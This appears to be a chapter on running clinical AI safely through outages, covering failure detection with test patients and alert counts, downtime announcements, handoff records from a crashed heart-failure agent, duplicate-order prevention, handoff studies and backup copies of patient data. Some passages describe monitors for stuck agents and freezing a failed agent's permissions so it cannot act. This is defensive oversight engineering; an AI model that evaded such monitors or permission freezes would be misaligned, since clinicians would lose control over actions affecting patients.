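Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites, while ongoing testing had found them at only nine. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. They were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so the survey can't establish how common malfunctions are. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar patterns across organizations and record systems.

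These were simple rules that an expert could read line by line. A machine-learning model that receives the wrong code for a drug may still produce a plausible score, and nobody can find the fault by reading a rule, so detection has to rely more on testing the tool from outside.

### How long silence has to last

Suppose an alerting tool sends two alerts an hour on average. If it sends none for an hour, it may have failed, or the patients may be well. The calculation below shows how long the silence must last before chance is an unlikely explanation.

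The usual assumption is that alerts follow a Poisson process. This means that they arrive at a constant average rate and that one alert makes the next neither more nor less likely. With two alerts an hour, the chance of an alert in any given minute is about 1 in 30, so the chance of none is 29/30. A silence of *t* hours requires 60*t* such minutes in a row, with a probability of (29/30)^(60*t*). Dividing the hour into ever shorter slices gives the exact formula:

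probability of no alerts in *t* hours = e^(−2*t*)

This falls to 1 in 1,000 when e^(−2*t*) = 0.001. Taking natural logarithms gives 2*t* = 6.91, so *t* = 3.45 hours. In the function table, the longest tolerable interruption for the sepsis alert was 1 hour.

A shorter limit on the gap between alerts would catch failures sooner but produce more false alarms. A working tool sends 48 alerts a day, so it has 48 gaps, and any gap longer than the limit sets off a false alarm.

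| Alarm after a silence of | Share of gaps that last this long by chance | False alarms from one working tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13.5% | 6 or 7 a day |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | About 6 a week |
| 3.45 hours | 0.1% | One every 3 weeks |
| 5 hours | 0.005% | One every 15 months |

Real alerts usually fit the Poisson assumption badly. If the rate drops to one alert every two hours at night, the 1-in-1,000 limit rises to almost 14 hours. Alerts also cluster, because a patient who is getting worse may trigger several, and this makes long gaps more common than the formula predicts.

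Silence reveals an outage sooner when many tools share one server. Ten tools that each send two alerts an hour would send 20 in total, so a silence from all of them would reach the 1-in-1,000 limit after about 21 minutes. But this only detects a failure of the whole server. If one tool stopped, the alerts from the other nine would hide it.

It would not have caught the amiodarone fault either, since that alert never stopped completely. Counting alerts each week might have caught it. The expected total was about 196 a week, and under the Poisson assumption the weekly count would normally vary by about 14 (the square root of 196). A sudden loss of 29%, or 57 alerts, would have stood out within a week or so. But the actual decline was gradual, so a program that compared each week with the last few would have adjusted to the lower counts. Comparing each week with the same week two years earlier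 would have been more likely to catch it.

### Test patients

A faster method is to test the tool at regular intervals. For example, a program could submit an invented patient with a high fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure every 5 minutes and check that the sepsis alert appears. An alarm set to go off after two missed tests would do so within about 10 minutes of a failure, however few real patients trigger alerts. Detecting the same failure from a lack of alerts takes about 20 times as long if the tool normally produces two an hour.

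An alert from the program's test is due at a known time, so its absence is immediately suspicious. A lack of alerts about real patients is harder to interpret because nobody knows when the next patient will develop sepsis.

The test has to follow the same route as a real patient's data. Many monitoring programs only check whether a server is on, and the server behind the amiodarone alert was on the whole time. A program that sends readings straight to the model would also miss a broken interface between the EHR and the AI. The test patient should therefore start in the EHR, and the program should check that the alert appears where nurses would see it. The hospital also has to label the test patient clearly and keep the alert off real wards' lists, so that staff don't go looking for the patient.

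Old test patients can make a broken alert appear to work. The amiodarone alert would have kept working for a test patient created before November 2009, because that record would have had the old code. A hospital should regularly create new test patients the same way staff enter real ones. It also needs test patients who should not trigger an alert, such as a healthy baby boy to test a mammogram alert.

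Wright and colleagues recommend testing alerts in the live system after every change to an alert and after major upgrades, including alerts that nobody meant to change. They also recommend monitoring the outside services that the alerts depend on. For clinical AI, those would include the model provider, which may update a model without any change on the hospital's side.

### Stopped, slow, outdated and wrong

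Test patients are best at catching a tool that has stopped. Other failures need different checks.

| Failure | What clinicians see | How to detect it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No alerts, or an error message | Test patients at fixed intervals | Minutes |
| Slow | A long wait | Timed requests | Minutes to an hour |
| Outdated | Normal-looking output | A new test reading that should reach the AI | Minutes |
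| Wrong | Normal-looking output | Tests with known answers, alert counts, review of real cases | Minutes to weeks |

Slow systems cause mistakes as well as delay. In the 2025 edition of *Contingency Planning*, ONC warns that if a user keeps typing while a form loads, the computer may save the keystrokes and put them in the wrong field without the user knowing. ONC treats an unacceptably slow system as a form of downtime. To detect it, ONC suggests placing a simple medication order for a test patient at midnight and having a workstation in a clinical area request the order's details every minute for 24 hours. The system counts as down if the average response time in any hour exceeds 5 seconds or is more than three standard deviations above the usual average. For important tasks such as looking up results, the system should ideally respond in under 2 seconds.

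An hourly average can stay below the 5-second limit even when a fifth of requests are very slow. If 48 of the 60 requests take 1 second and the other 12 take 15 seconds, the average is 3.8 seconds. A hospital could also set a limit on the share of slow requests and check it every 10 minutes. AI tools need their own limits, since a tool like Scout normally takes minutes to summarize a record. ONC also recommends giving users an easy way to report slowness.

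Outdated data are simple to detect if somebody has set a limit on how old data can be. A program can enter a new reading for a test patient and measure how long it takes to reach the AI. The age of the latest real reading is a less reliable measure, because on a quiet night there may be no new readings to send.

Wrong output is the hardest failure to detect. A test with a known answer works well for a fixed rule, but a language model may word its answer differently each time, so the test has to check for the essential fact, such as the allergy in the test patient's record. A tool can pass every test and still do badly with real patients if they differ from the test patients. A change in the number of alerts can reveal this, as it did with the sepsis model early in the pandemic, but someone must then investigate the cause.

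Clinicians can also review a random sample of real output. Suppose 5% of an agent's messages contain an error and a nurse reviews 20 of them a day. Her chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, on the first day and about 95% after three days. This assumes that she recognizes every error she sees, which is optimistic if the messages are well written.

### How many false alarms to accept

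Even good tests sometimes fail when the tool is working. Suppose a working tool fails one test in 1,000, perhaps because of a brief network delay. If the tool is tested every 5 minutes (288 times a day) and a single failure triggers an alarm, there would be a false alarm about every three and a half days. A hospital with 30 such tools would get eight or nine false alarms a day, and staff might soon start to ignore the alarms.

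Waiting for a second miss before raising the alarm adds only 5 minutes and removes most false alarms. If misses were independent, two in a row would happen by chance about once in a million tests, or roughly once in nine years for each tool. Real misses often come together, because a network problem that blocks one test may block the next, so false alarms would be more common than that.

The number of missed tests that should trigger an alert depends on the function. A note-drafting tool that staff can do without until the end of the shift could miss several tests before anyone gets a page. For an urgent function, the hospital could alert IT staff after the first miss and nurses after the second. A person might also need to confirm messages to patients, because falsely telling 240 heart failure patients that their monitoring had stopped could prompt dozens of worried phone calls. If that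 person doesn't respond within a set time, the message should go out anyway.

### Declaring the outage

Detecting an outage is of little use unless clinicians are told about it. ONC recommends a written downtime policy that covers when to declare a downtime, who is in charge on the clinical and technical sides, how to notify everyone and how often to send updates. Clinical units should have a paper copy. ONC's guide was written for EHR failures, and each hospital has to choose the roles itself.

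A hospital could let either the on-call IT technician or the nursing supervisor on duty declare an AI outage without the other's agreement, because the technician can see failed tests and the supervisor hears about problems from the wards. For urgent functions, two missed tests could automatically count as a declaration, so that nobody has to decide at 3 a.m. whether to wake people up. If a clinician suspects the AI is giving wrong advice, the supervisor should be able to declare an outage first and have someone investigate afterward.

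Clinicians also need one number to call when something seems wrong. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised the software developers and the people in charge of patient safety, because the information hadn't reached anyone who could act on it.

The announcement has to correct people's beliefs about what is working. For the heart failure agent, it might read:

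> The heart failure agent has stopped and is not monitoring patients. It last passed a test at 2:05 a.m. Patient records, ordering and phones work normally. Cardiology nurses should open the handoff record and call the urgent patients first. The next update will be at 2:45 a.m. For questions, the nursing supervisor is at extension 4100.

The time of the last passed test matters more than the time of the announcement, because the agent may have missed patients at any point in between. If the failure involved old data or wrong advice, the last passed test could be days or weeks before the announcement, and someone would have to review the affected patients. Listing what still works prevents the opposite kind of mode confusion, in which staff hear "the system is down" and switch to paper even though the EHR is working. Giving the time of the next update keeps staff from assuming that silence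 means the problem is over.

The AI's status should appear wherever people would otherwise rely on it, such as beside the alert list for an alerting tool. ONC suggests a notice on the login page when a clinical interface isn't working properly, or a warning in the EHR when an attempt to send or retrieve data fails. A login notice can't be the only one, because it won't reach a nurse who logged in before the failure. A background agent may have no screen that anyone watches, so notice of its failure has to go directly to whoever takes over. Sarter and Woods suggested signaling mode changes by sound or touch, since users' eyes are often busy. On a ward full of alarms, a hospital should probably reserve sounds for failures of urgent functions.

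The announcement also has to go out through a channel that still works. ONC advises against relying on email, websites or internet-based phones to announce an EHR failure if they share the EHR's computing infrastructure, and gives a mobile phone call tree as an alternative. The program that runs the tests likewise needs to run on separate infrastructure from the AI. If both run on the same server, they may stop together and no alarm will sound. A second program elsewhere can check that the first is still running, which partly answers Bainbridge's question about who would notice a failed alarm.

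In a call tree, each person who gets the news phones several others. If everyone calls three people and each call takes 2 minutes, the news reaches 39 people in 18 minutes. But if one of the first three doesn't answer, that person and the 12 below them won't get the news. Each caller should therefore also have the call lists of the people they phone, and make the calls of anyone who doesn't answer.

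## What the AI agent hands over, and how a clinician accepts it

The announcement for the heart failure agent directed the cardiology nurses to the handoff record. The hospital stores this record outside the agent, but the agent can't add to it after a crash, so it has to make every entry beforehand.

The agent should therefore note each order before sending it. If it sends the order first and crashes before making the note, nobody knows about the order. If it crashes after making the note, the order may never have gone out, but that is easier to deal with because a nurse can look for an order that is on her list. Databases use the same method, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

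Each action in the record then moves from "prepared" to "sent", and to "confirmed" once the receiving person or system has answered. An action that stops at "sent" is the most awkward to take over, because it may or may not have happened.

If the agent can no longer write to the record, it should stop taking on new work, because nobody could take that work over. Nurses also need to be able to open the record without logging in through the agent's software, and a copy can go into the read-only backup.

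### One patient's record

Suppose Ruth Hale, a 71-year-old patient with heart failure, wakes up short of breath and messages the agent from home at 1:50 a.m. The agent asks about her symptoms, checks her recent weights and prepares an order, which a doctor must sign. For three days, the order adds a second daily 40 mg tablet of furosemide, a diuretic that helps the body get rid of fluid. The agent sends the order at 2:03 and stops working soon after 2:05, before any confirmation arrives.

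| Field | Entry when the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| Patient | Ruth Hale, 71, with her date of birth, record number and phone number |
| Goal | Relieve fluid build-up at home, and get her to a hospital if she gets worse |
| Actions completed | 1:51–1:57, asked about symptoms: breathless lying down, no chest pain, no fainting. 2:01, prepared order HF-20461 |
| Actions sent but unconfirmed | 2:03, sent order HF-20461 to the on-call cardiologist for signature. 2:03, paged the heart failure nurse on duty |
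| Tasks due | Phone her before 3:00 a.m. Get her weight at 7:00 a.m. Arrange a blood test for potassium and kidney function if the dose changes |
| Evidence used | Her messages; home weights of 72.3 kg and, three days later, 74.6 kg; medicine list; potassium result |
| Last valid data | Message, 1:57 a.m. Medicine list, 2:00 a.m. Weight, 7:10 a.m. yesterday. Potassium, nine days ago |
| Uncertainties | No blood pressure reading. Unclear whether she took yesterday's tablet |
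| Promises to the patient | 2:04, told her that a clinician would phone before 3:00, to leave her tablets unchanged until then, and to call an ambulance if her breathing got worse |
| Responsible clinician | Nobody has accepted. Nurse paged, cardiologist asked to sign |

Knowing the agent's goal lets the nurse choose another way to achieve it. For example, if Mrs. Hale can no longer speak in full sentences, the nurse should call an ambulance instead of spending time on the tablet.

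The handover should have separate fields for the evidence and its age. Without the age, a clinician could assume that a weight gain of 2.3 kg in three days is current, when the last weight is almost 19 hours old. The potassium result is nine days old, and furosemide can lower potassium, so the cardiologist may want a new test before signing.

Promises are easy to leave out of a handover because they don't look like clinical data. But Mrs. Hale is waiting for a call and won't change her tablets until it comes. If nobody phones, she may decide that the clinic isn't worried about her.

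The last field separates people the agent has contacted from people who have agreed to act. Without that distinction, the nurse and the cardiologist might each assume that the other was handling the case.

A record can also preserve how reliable each piece of evidence is. *StrokeGuard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guides a bystander through checking someone's face, arms and speech for signs of a stroke. For each finding, the system stores whether the evidence was a video or, if filming failed, the bystander's written description. A later description can't overwrite a completed video assessment. The heart failure record could likewise show whether a weight came from a connected scale or was typed in by the patient. Yang and colleagues compared users' ratings of the system and a paper form in a simulated emergency, so it isn't known whether clinicians make better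 decisions with its reports.

### Keeping one order from becoming two

The nurse doesn't know what happened to order HF-20461. It may never have reached the EHR, it may be waiting for a signature, or the cardiologist may already have signed it. If she assumes it was lost and asks for a new one, both could go through. Mrs. Hale would then take 120 mg of furosemide a day instead of the intended 80 mg, which could leave her dehydrated and dizzy. If the nurse assumes it arrived and it didn't, Mrs. Hale gets no extra treatment.

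The order number is there to prevent duplicate orders. The agent creates it while preparing the order and saves it in the record before sending anything. The EHR stores the number with the order. If the agent gets no reply and sends the order again, it uses the same number, and the EHR reports that it already has that order instead of creating another. Software engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. StrokeGuard applies the idea to incoming results by checking which session, stage and task each one belongs to, so a result that arrives twice counts only once.

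The method fails if the same treatment change gets a second number, which could happen if the agent restarts from an earlier point and prepares the order again. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) mentions this risk in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can resume an agent from a saved state, but the replay can repeat actions the agent has already taken in the outside world.

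A new order from a clinician also gets a new number, so the EHR can't detect that it duplicates the agent's. The nurse therefore has to search for HF-20461 before anyone writes another order.

| What she finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Signed order | Explain the change to the patient, and don't request another order |
| Unsigned order | Ask the cardiologist to sign or reject that order |
| No trace of the order | Cancel the number so that the EHR refuses the order if it arrives later, then ask the cardiologist to decide on a new one |

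The last row covers an order stuck in a queue between two systems, which could still arrive hours later. Some EHRs may be unable to cancel an order they haven't received. In that case, someone has to clear the queue, or check the patient's orders again once the connection recovers.

Phone calls and text messages have no such filter. The nurse can only ask Mrs. Hale which messages she has received and which tablets she has taken.

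### From stopping the agent to accepting the work

The first step is to make sure the agent has stopped. Cloud services often restart crashed programs automatically, so the agent could come back at 2:30 and start messaging patients while the nurses are phoning them. The on-call IT technician should switch off automatic restarts and then freeze the agent's permissions, so that the EHR, the messaging service and the phone system all reject its requests. Freezing permissions in those systems works even if the technician can't reach the agent itself. This is simpler if the agent has few permissions to begin with. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, includes minimal permissions, channels for people to take over, and audit logs among an agent's core components.

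Freezing the agent doesn't recall anything it has already sent, so staff still need to check the unconfirmed actions. They must also keep their own access to the handoff record and the logs.

Next, the nurse in charge ranks the tasks by how soon a delay would cause harm. Mrs. Hale comes near the top because she is breathless and expects a call before 3:00. If two tasks are similarly urgent, an unconfirmed treatment change should usually come before a task the agent never started, because the change may already be under way with no one monitoring it.

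The nurse in charge then assigns each patient to one named person. If the work were split by task, one nurse might phone Mrs. Hale while another sorted out the order, and neither would know what the other had told her or the doctor.

Assigning a patient doesn't complete the handoff. The nurse who receives the case restates it in her own words and says what she will do:

> Ruth Hale woke up breathless, and her weight was up 2.3 kilos yesterday morning. The agent prepared an order for an extra furosemide tablet a day, but we don't know if it arrived. She expects a call before three and knows not to change her tablets yet. I'm calling her now, and then I'll look for the order.

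At an ordinary shift change, the person going home would correct any mistakes in the nurse's summary. The agent can't, so a colleague has to listen with the record open. The colleague might point out that there is no blood pressure reading, which the nurse can ask about on the phone. Once the two agree, the nurse takes over the case by entering her name and the time in the record. She can't sign the order, so the cardiologist has to accept that part separately.

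A nurse must also be able to refuse, for example because she is already dealing with an emergency. If she refuses, or doesn't answer within a set time such as 10 minutes, the case goes to the backup role in the function table, which for this agent is the on-call cardiology team. Until somebody accepts, the nurse in charge remains responsible for finding someone, so that the case isn't left with nobody if several people decline it.

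Restating every case would take too long with 240 open threads. The nurses can restate the urgent patients' cases and every unconfirmed treatment change, and accept the routine check-ins as a list.

### What shift changes can teach

The best evidence for this kind of handoff comes from hospital doctors passing on their patients at the end of a shift. I-PASS is a routine for doing this, and its letters stand for the five parts in the table below.

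| Part of I-PASS | At a shift change | After an agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The outgoing doctor's judgment | An urgency label, which may be out of date |
| Patient summary | The outgoing doctor's account | Goal, evidence and completed actions |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Tasks due and unconfirmed actions |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | Uncertainties, and any plan that the agent saved |
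| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the case, and the outgoing one corrects it | A nurse restates the case, and a colleague checks it against the record |

Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied I-PASS in nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors again for six months at the same time of year. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, attended a two-hour workshop and practiced in a one-hour simulation. Senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. I-PASS required both a written and a spoken handoff for each patient.

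Research nurses looked for errors by reviewing patient records, incident reports and reports from staff for 10,740 admissions. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
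| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Harm that no handoff could have prevented hardly changed, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from the hospitals becoming safer in general or treating healthier children. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as the 2.4 minutes they took before.

But the study had no comparison group, so errors might have fallen without the program. The two hospitals with the most errors at the start also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates often drop on their own. Errors did not change significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though handoffs improved at all nine. The research nurses knew which period they were collecting data for. The two doctors initially agreed on only about 70% of the incidents and settled the rest by discussion.

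Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better patient outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* compared 1,012 patients before I-PASS with 972 afterward and found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. Many things besides handoffs affect those outcomes, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Most of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved.

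The structure of I-PASS should also work in an agent outage, because a nurse needs to know how sick a patient is and what comes next, regardless of who or what was doing the work before. Restating the case probably helps too, but nobody knows how much of the benefit came from that step, because Starmer and colleagues introduced it together with the other changes. The handoffs they studied were between doctors who had both trained in the method and met at a planned time. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that even the use of I-PASS by more experienced physicians and in other settings still needs attention.

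The small fall in medication errors could easily be due to chance, so in cases like Mrs. Hale's, a hospital shouldn't rely on a good conversation to prevent a double dose. It still needs the order number and the search for it.

The time budget gave four nurses 15 minutes to read the record and divide up 24 urgent patients. At 2.5 minutes per patient, each nurse would spend all 15 minutes on her six patients, leaving no time to divide them up. Accepting patients this way would also occupy a colleague for each nurse. The hospital would have to find those colleagues, or let each nurse start calling as soon as she has accepted her first patient.

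### Notes written by AI

The handoff record is a list, but some nurses would rather read a paragraph, so a hospital could have a second language model turn the failed agent's record into a short note. Studies of AI-written notes in emergency departments give some idea of the errors this might add.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that wrote notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. The researchers used 1,600 patient records from a New York hospital. Simple rules copied the test results, vital signs and medicines into each note, and a version of Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, wrote the patient's story and the plan. Three emergency physicians rated the AI's note and the doctor's original note for each of 50 patients, on scales from 1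 to 5.

| | AI-written notes | Physician-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Rate of incorrectness | 9.6% | 2.0% |

The AI notes were incorrect almost five times as often. Invented facts were rare, and the physicians thought they posed little or no risk. Faulty logic and missing information were more serious. The physicians gave the AI notes a safety score of 2, one step short of life-threatening, in 11 of 150 ratings for faulty logic and 13 of 150 for missing information. They rated none of the errors life-threatening.

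Automated scores gave the opposite result. On a measure of how well a note agreed with the patient's records, the AI notes scored 0.691 and the physicians' notes 0.456. Doctors may write down things they learned at the bedside that aren't in the rest of the records, which could lower their scores without making their notes worse. A hospital that checked its handoff notes only with software could choose the less safe ones.

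The physicians who rated the notes had also helped prepare the training data, so they weren't independent judges. The model is far behind those available in 2026, so the 9.6% is best read as a historical result.

Newer results are more favorable, though they come from a different kind of note. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases with and without an AI assistant. The urgent care journal JUCM reported that notes written with the assistant scored higher than manual ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). The AI's unedited drafts scored even higher for completeness, at 4.34, so the physicians' editing seems to have removed some details the reviewers wanted. These quality ratings don't show how often a note contained a dangerous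 mistake.

Other researchers are testing smaller parts of the job. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared one-sentence summaries by an AI and by physicians for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models extract structured information from invented nursing handovers. None of these studies had an AI summarize the work of another AI that had stopped halfway.

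The most important fact in a handover may be that something is unknown. If a model turns "sent, not confirmed" into "the agent increased her diuretic", it hides the main danger, which is that the order may not have gone through. Hospitals can avoid this by dividing the work as Hartman and colleagues did. Software rules should copy the order numbers, times and states directly from the record, and any AI-written paragraph should appear below them, labeled as such. The nurses will then still have the list if the model that writes the paragraph is also down.

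### When the agent is still working

Many agents hand work to people during normal operation, for example when a patient reports a worrying symptom. In these planned escalations, the agent is still running, so it can finish its sentence to the patient, write a summary of the case, answer questions about it and wait for someone to accept the handover. After a crash it can do none of this, and many cases arrive at once. Most published designs deal with planned escalation.

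*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most developed handovers from AI to clinician. Google's g-AMIE system interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. When it has enough information, it ends the interview and drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reviews both on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with help from 10 physicians. The screen shows the full interview on the left, the note in the middle, and the message on the right. The physician can edit both drafts, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

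Two features of the cockpit are worth copying: it shows the original interview beside the summary, so the physician can check one against the other, and it requires the physician to make an explicit decision before any advice reaches the patient. In 60 simulated consultations with actors, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than the clinicians working under the same restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the setup doesn't match normal practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

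But g-AMIE writes its note only after the interview, so if it crashed halfway through, there would be no note to review. It does update an internal summary of the patient before each reply, and a hospital could save that summary outside the system as part of a handoff record. Because the physician can do the review at any later time, a hospital would also need a deadline and a backup reviewer so that no case goes unreviewed.

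*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) arranges several AI agents in levels modeled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent rates a case's risk and its own confidence, explains its reasoning and can flag the case for the next level. One flag is enough to escalate it. The higher level can then accept the case or send it back with feedback, and some cases go to a human clinician. Requests for human review often came from agents that reported very high confidence, usually because they had rated the risk as high or critical. Escalating only when confidence was low would have missed many of those cases. In a study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%, which is still low for deciding who needs urgent care.

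Refusing a case makes sense while the lower level is working. But after a failure the case can't be sent back, so whoever refuses it has to pass it to another person at the same level or higher. The system also chooses its agents at the start and doesn't add more when a case escalates, which is like a hospital using an on-call list that hasn't been updated since the morning.

Zhu and colleagues looked at the documentation of three customer service tools, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce. When an AI agent passes a conversation to a person, these tools supply the history or a summary, but none of the documentation describes a check that the person has understood it. Zhu and colleagues propose that the receiving team explain what it is taking on, apply the information to a case and identify what is still unresolved. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge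 that someone can repeat a handoff correctly without fully understanding it.

For Mrs. Hale, a colleague could ask the nurse what she would do if the order turned up signed at 4:00. A nurse who had only memorized the summary might not realize that Mrs. Hale could get two extra tablets a day. Asking takes a few seconds, so it is practical for unconfirmed treatment changes even on a busy night.

An agent may also get stuck without crashing or reaching a planned escalation, for example by repeating the same request without making progress. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second agent that watches for signs of this, including repeated identical actions and unusually long delays, and then hands the task to a person with the conversation so far, any partial results and an explanation of what went wrong. In tests of a prototype, 83.6% of 517 runs succeeded with the monitor and 75.8%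 of 512 runs without it. Only three runs led to a handoff, and only one of those succeeded, so handoffs can't explain the improvement. The runs also lasted about a tenth of a millisecond each, far too short for a language model to do any real work. A monitor is a reasonable idea, but these tests are very weak evidence for it.

A hospital could use the same handoff record for both planned escalations and failures. When the heart failure agent escalates a breathless patient to a nurse, the nurse would open that record instead of a separate summary. She would learn where to find the unconfirmed actions, and she would notice if the agent had stopped filling in a field. Since the agent would still be running, she could ask it about anything missing and report the gap before an outage.

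## Keeping patient data within reach

The handoff record includes the evidence the agent used for Ruth Hale, but not the rest of her medical history. If the EHR failed too, the cardiologist couldn't look up her allergies or earlier kidney results before deciding on a larger dose of furosemide. Hospitals therefore keep copies of patient records in several places. Some copies are only minutes old but become unavailable when the network fails, while others survive almost any failure but are soon out of date.

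### What clinicians need first

In the first hour, a clinician needs enough information to avoid a serious mistake with each patient. It should fit on a page.

| Needed in the first hour | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Identity, with bed or phone number | Staff treat the wrong patient, or can't reach one at home |
| Allergies | A doctor prescribes a drug that the patient has reacted to before |
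| Current medicines and last doses | The patient gets a dose twice or misses one |
| Main medical problems | A doctor picks a treatment that is unsafe with, say, kidney disease |
| Recent results | Nobody can tell whether an abnormal result is new |
| Pending orders | Staff forget a test or order it again |
| Resuscitation status | Staff try to revive a patient who has refused it, or fail to revive one who wants it |

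After a day of an outage, clinicians also need scan reports, specialists' advice, fluid records and the operating schedule. New patients will have arrived by then, and staff need temporary record numbers for them and a way to find their earlier records.

A week into an outage, many of the original patients have gone home, so a copy of the first day's ward list is of little use. Staff need older results for comparison, treatment plans such as chemotherapy schedules, and lists of referrals and appointments. They also need a way to receive new results. In the three-week English pathology failure, the two hospitals could not send results to each other electronically, according to Scantlebury and colleagues.

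A ward's backup usually covers only its own patients. The heart failure agent's patients are at home, so they may not be on any ward's printout. The hospital has to add them and their phone numbers to a backup list, or the nurses who take over won't have the first-hour information for the patients they call.

### Five places to keep a copy

The EHR still works when only the AI fails or when the AI runs on missing or old data, so staff will rarely need the five kinds of copy below, though all five survive. The table covers the other three situations. A standby site is a second data center that can run the whole EHR. Outside records are those held by other hospitals, family doctors and pharmacies.

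| Copy | EHR outage | Total outage | Degraded EHR | How it is refreshed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby site | Survives | Survives, but staff need a connection to reach it | Helps if the fault is in the main servers | Continuous or frequent copying | Takes hours to start; may receive the same errors or malware |
| Read-only backup on the network | Survives | Fails with the network | Helps if it has its own server | Automatic copying, ideally at least hourly | Login fails, or copying stops and nobody notices |
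| Local downtime computer | Survives | Survives with emergency power, unless malware reaches it | Helps | Scheduled reports sent over the network | Someone unplugs it, or reports stop arriving |
| Printed summaries | Survive | Survive | Help | Staff print new ones | Go out of date; printers may fail first |
| Outside records | Usually survive | Need a working phone or internet connection | Help | Other organizations update them | Leave out the current stay; the other organization may disconnect |

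These copies don't correct errors in the EHR. If someone recorded the wrong allergy yesterday, today's copies probably contain the same mistake.

Printing is a good last resort only if staff do it before they need the copies. *When disasters strike the emergency department* describes a hardware failure at a 1,065-bed academic hospital in January 2018. The failure disrupted network drives, imaging and wireless internet, and staff later discovered that printing had failed too. The hospital closed its emergency department to new patients for five hours, for the first time in its history. A ward that waits for confirmation of an outage may therefore find that it can no longer print. A downtime computer can still print to a printer attached by cable, provided both have power.

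A hospital can lose access to outside records at the same time as its own. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Portuguese hospitals lost access to their EHRs within minutes. They also lost phones and internet, so they couldn't coordinate with each other, according to *When the lights went out*.

In a cyberattack, the other organization may disconnect on purpose. *Nursing Downtime Preparedness* (Elkind, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) describes a ransomware attack on a behavioral health hospital that shared EHR connections with a community hospital. Staff quickly cut those connections to protect the community hospital. The attack also disabled the servers and computers that the behavioral hospital kept for downtime, and its EHR was down for 32 days. The two organizations worked together to find paper forms for staff to use in the meantime.

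A backup that refreshes every few minutes needs a connection to the EHR, and malware can spread through that connection. Disconnecting the backup protects it, but its data then becomes out of date. A hospital therefore needs at least one recent copy for ordinary failures and one isolated copy for attacks.

### What the SAFER guide specifies

ONC's 2025 edition of *Contingency Planning* gives figures for many of these arrangements.

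| Arrangement | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Read-only backup | Refresh it often, ideally at least hourly, and let users print from it |
| Backup computer on a unit | Connect it to a battery supply or an outlet on the emergency generator |
| Emergency logins | Give staff reliable access to the login details, which may differ from their usual ones |
| Paper forms | Keep enough in each care area for at least 8 hours, covering orders, medicines, laboratory tests and radiology |
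| Full backup | Make an encrypted copy every day and store it off site |
| Separated storage | Keep backups apart from normal file storage, for example with an air gap (no connection to the network) |
| Standby site, for a large hospital | Put it more than 50 miles away, and be able to start it in under 8 hours |
| Power | Have batteries or a flywheel for at least 10 minutes, and a generator with 2 days of fuel |

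The guide also recommends keeping several backups made at different times. If malware entered the system on Monday and nobody noticed until Thursday, Thursday's backup may be infected, but Sunday's should be clean. Restoring Sunday's copy would lose the records made since then, so ONC advises backing up the most important data as close to real time as possible.

ONC says hospitals should ideally activate the standby site before an unplanned outage has lasted 2 hours. If a hospital waits almost that long and the site takes almost 8 hours to start, wards will be without the EHR for nearly 10 hours, but they may have only enough paper forms for 8. A hospital with a slow standby site should therefore stock more forms.

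When another company hosts the EHR, ONC expects that company to back up the data well enough for a full recovery. Backups protect the data from permanent loss, but nurses can't read it while the company is restoring it, so the hospital still needs its own read-only copy.

### How old the copy is

Suppose the read-only backup refreshes every hour. The copy can then be up to an hour old when the EHR fails, and on average it is 30 minutes old. It keeps getting older until the outage ends.

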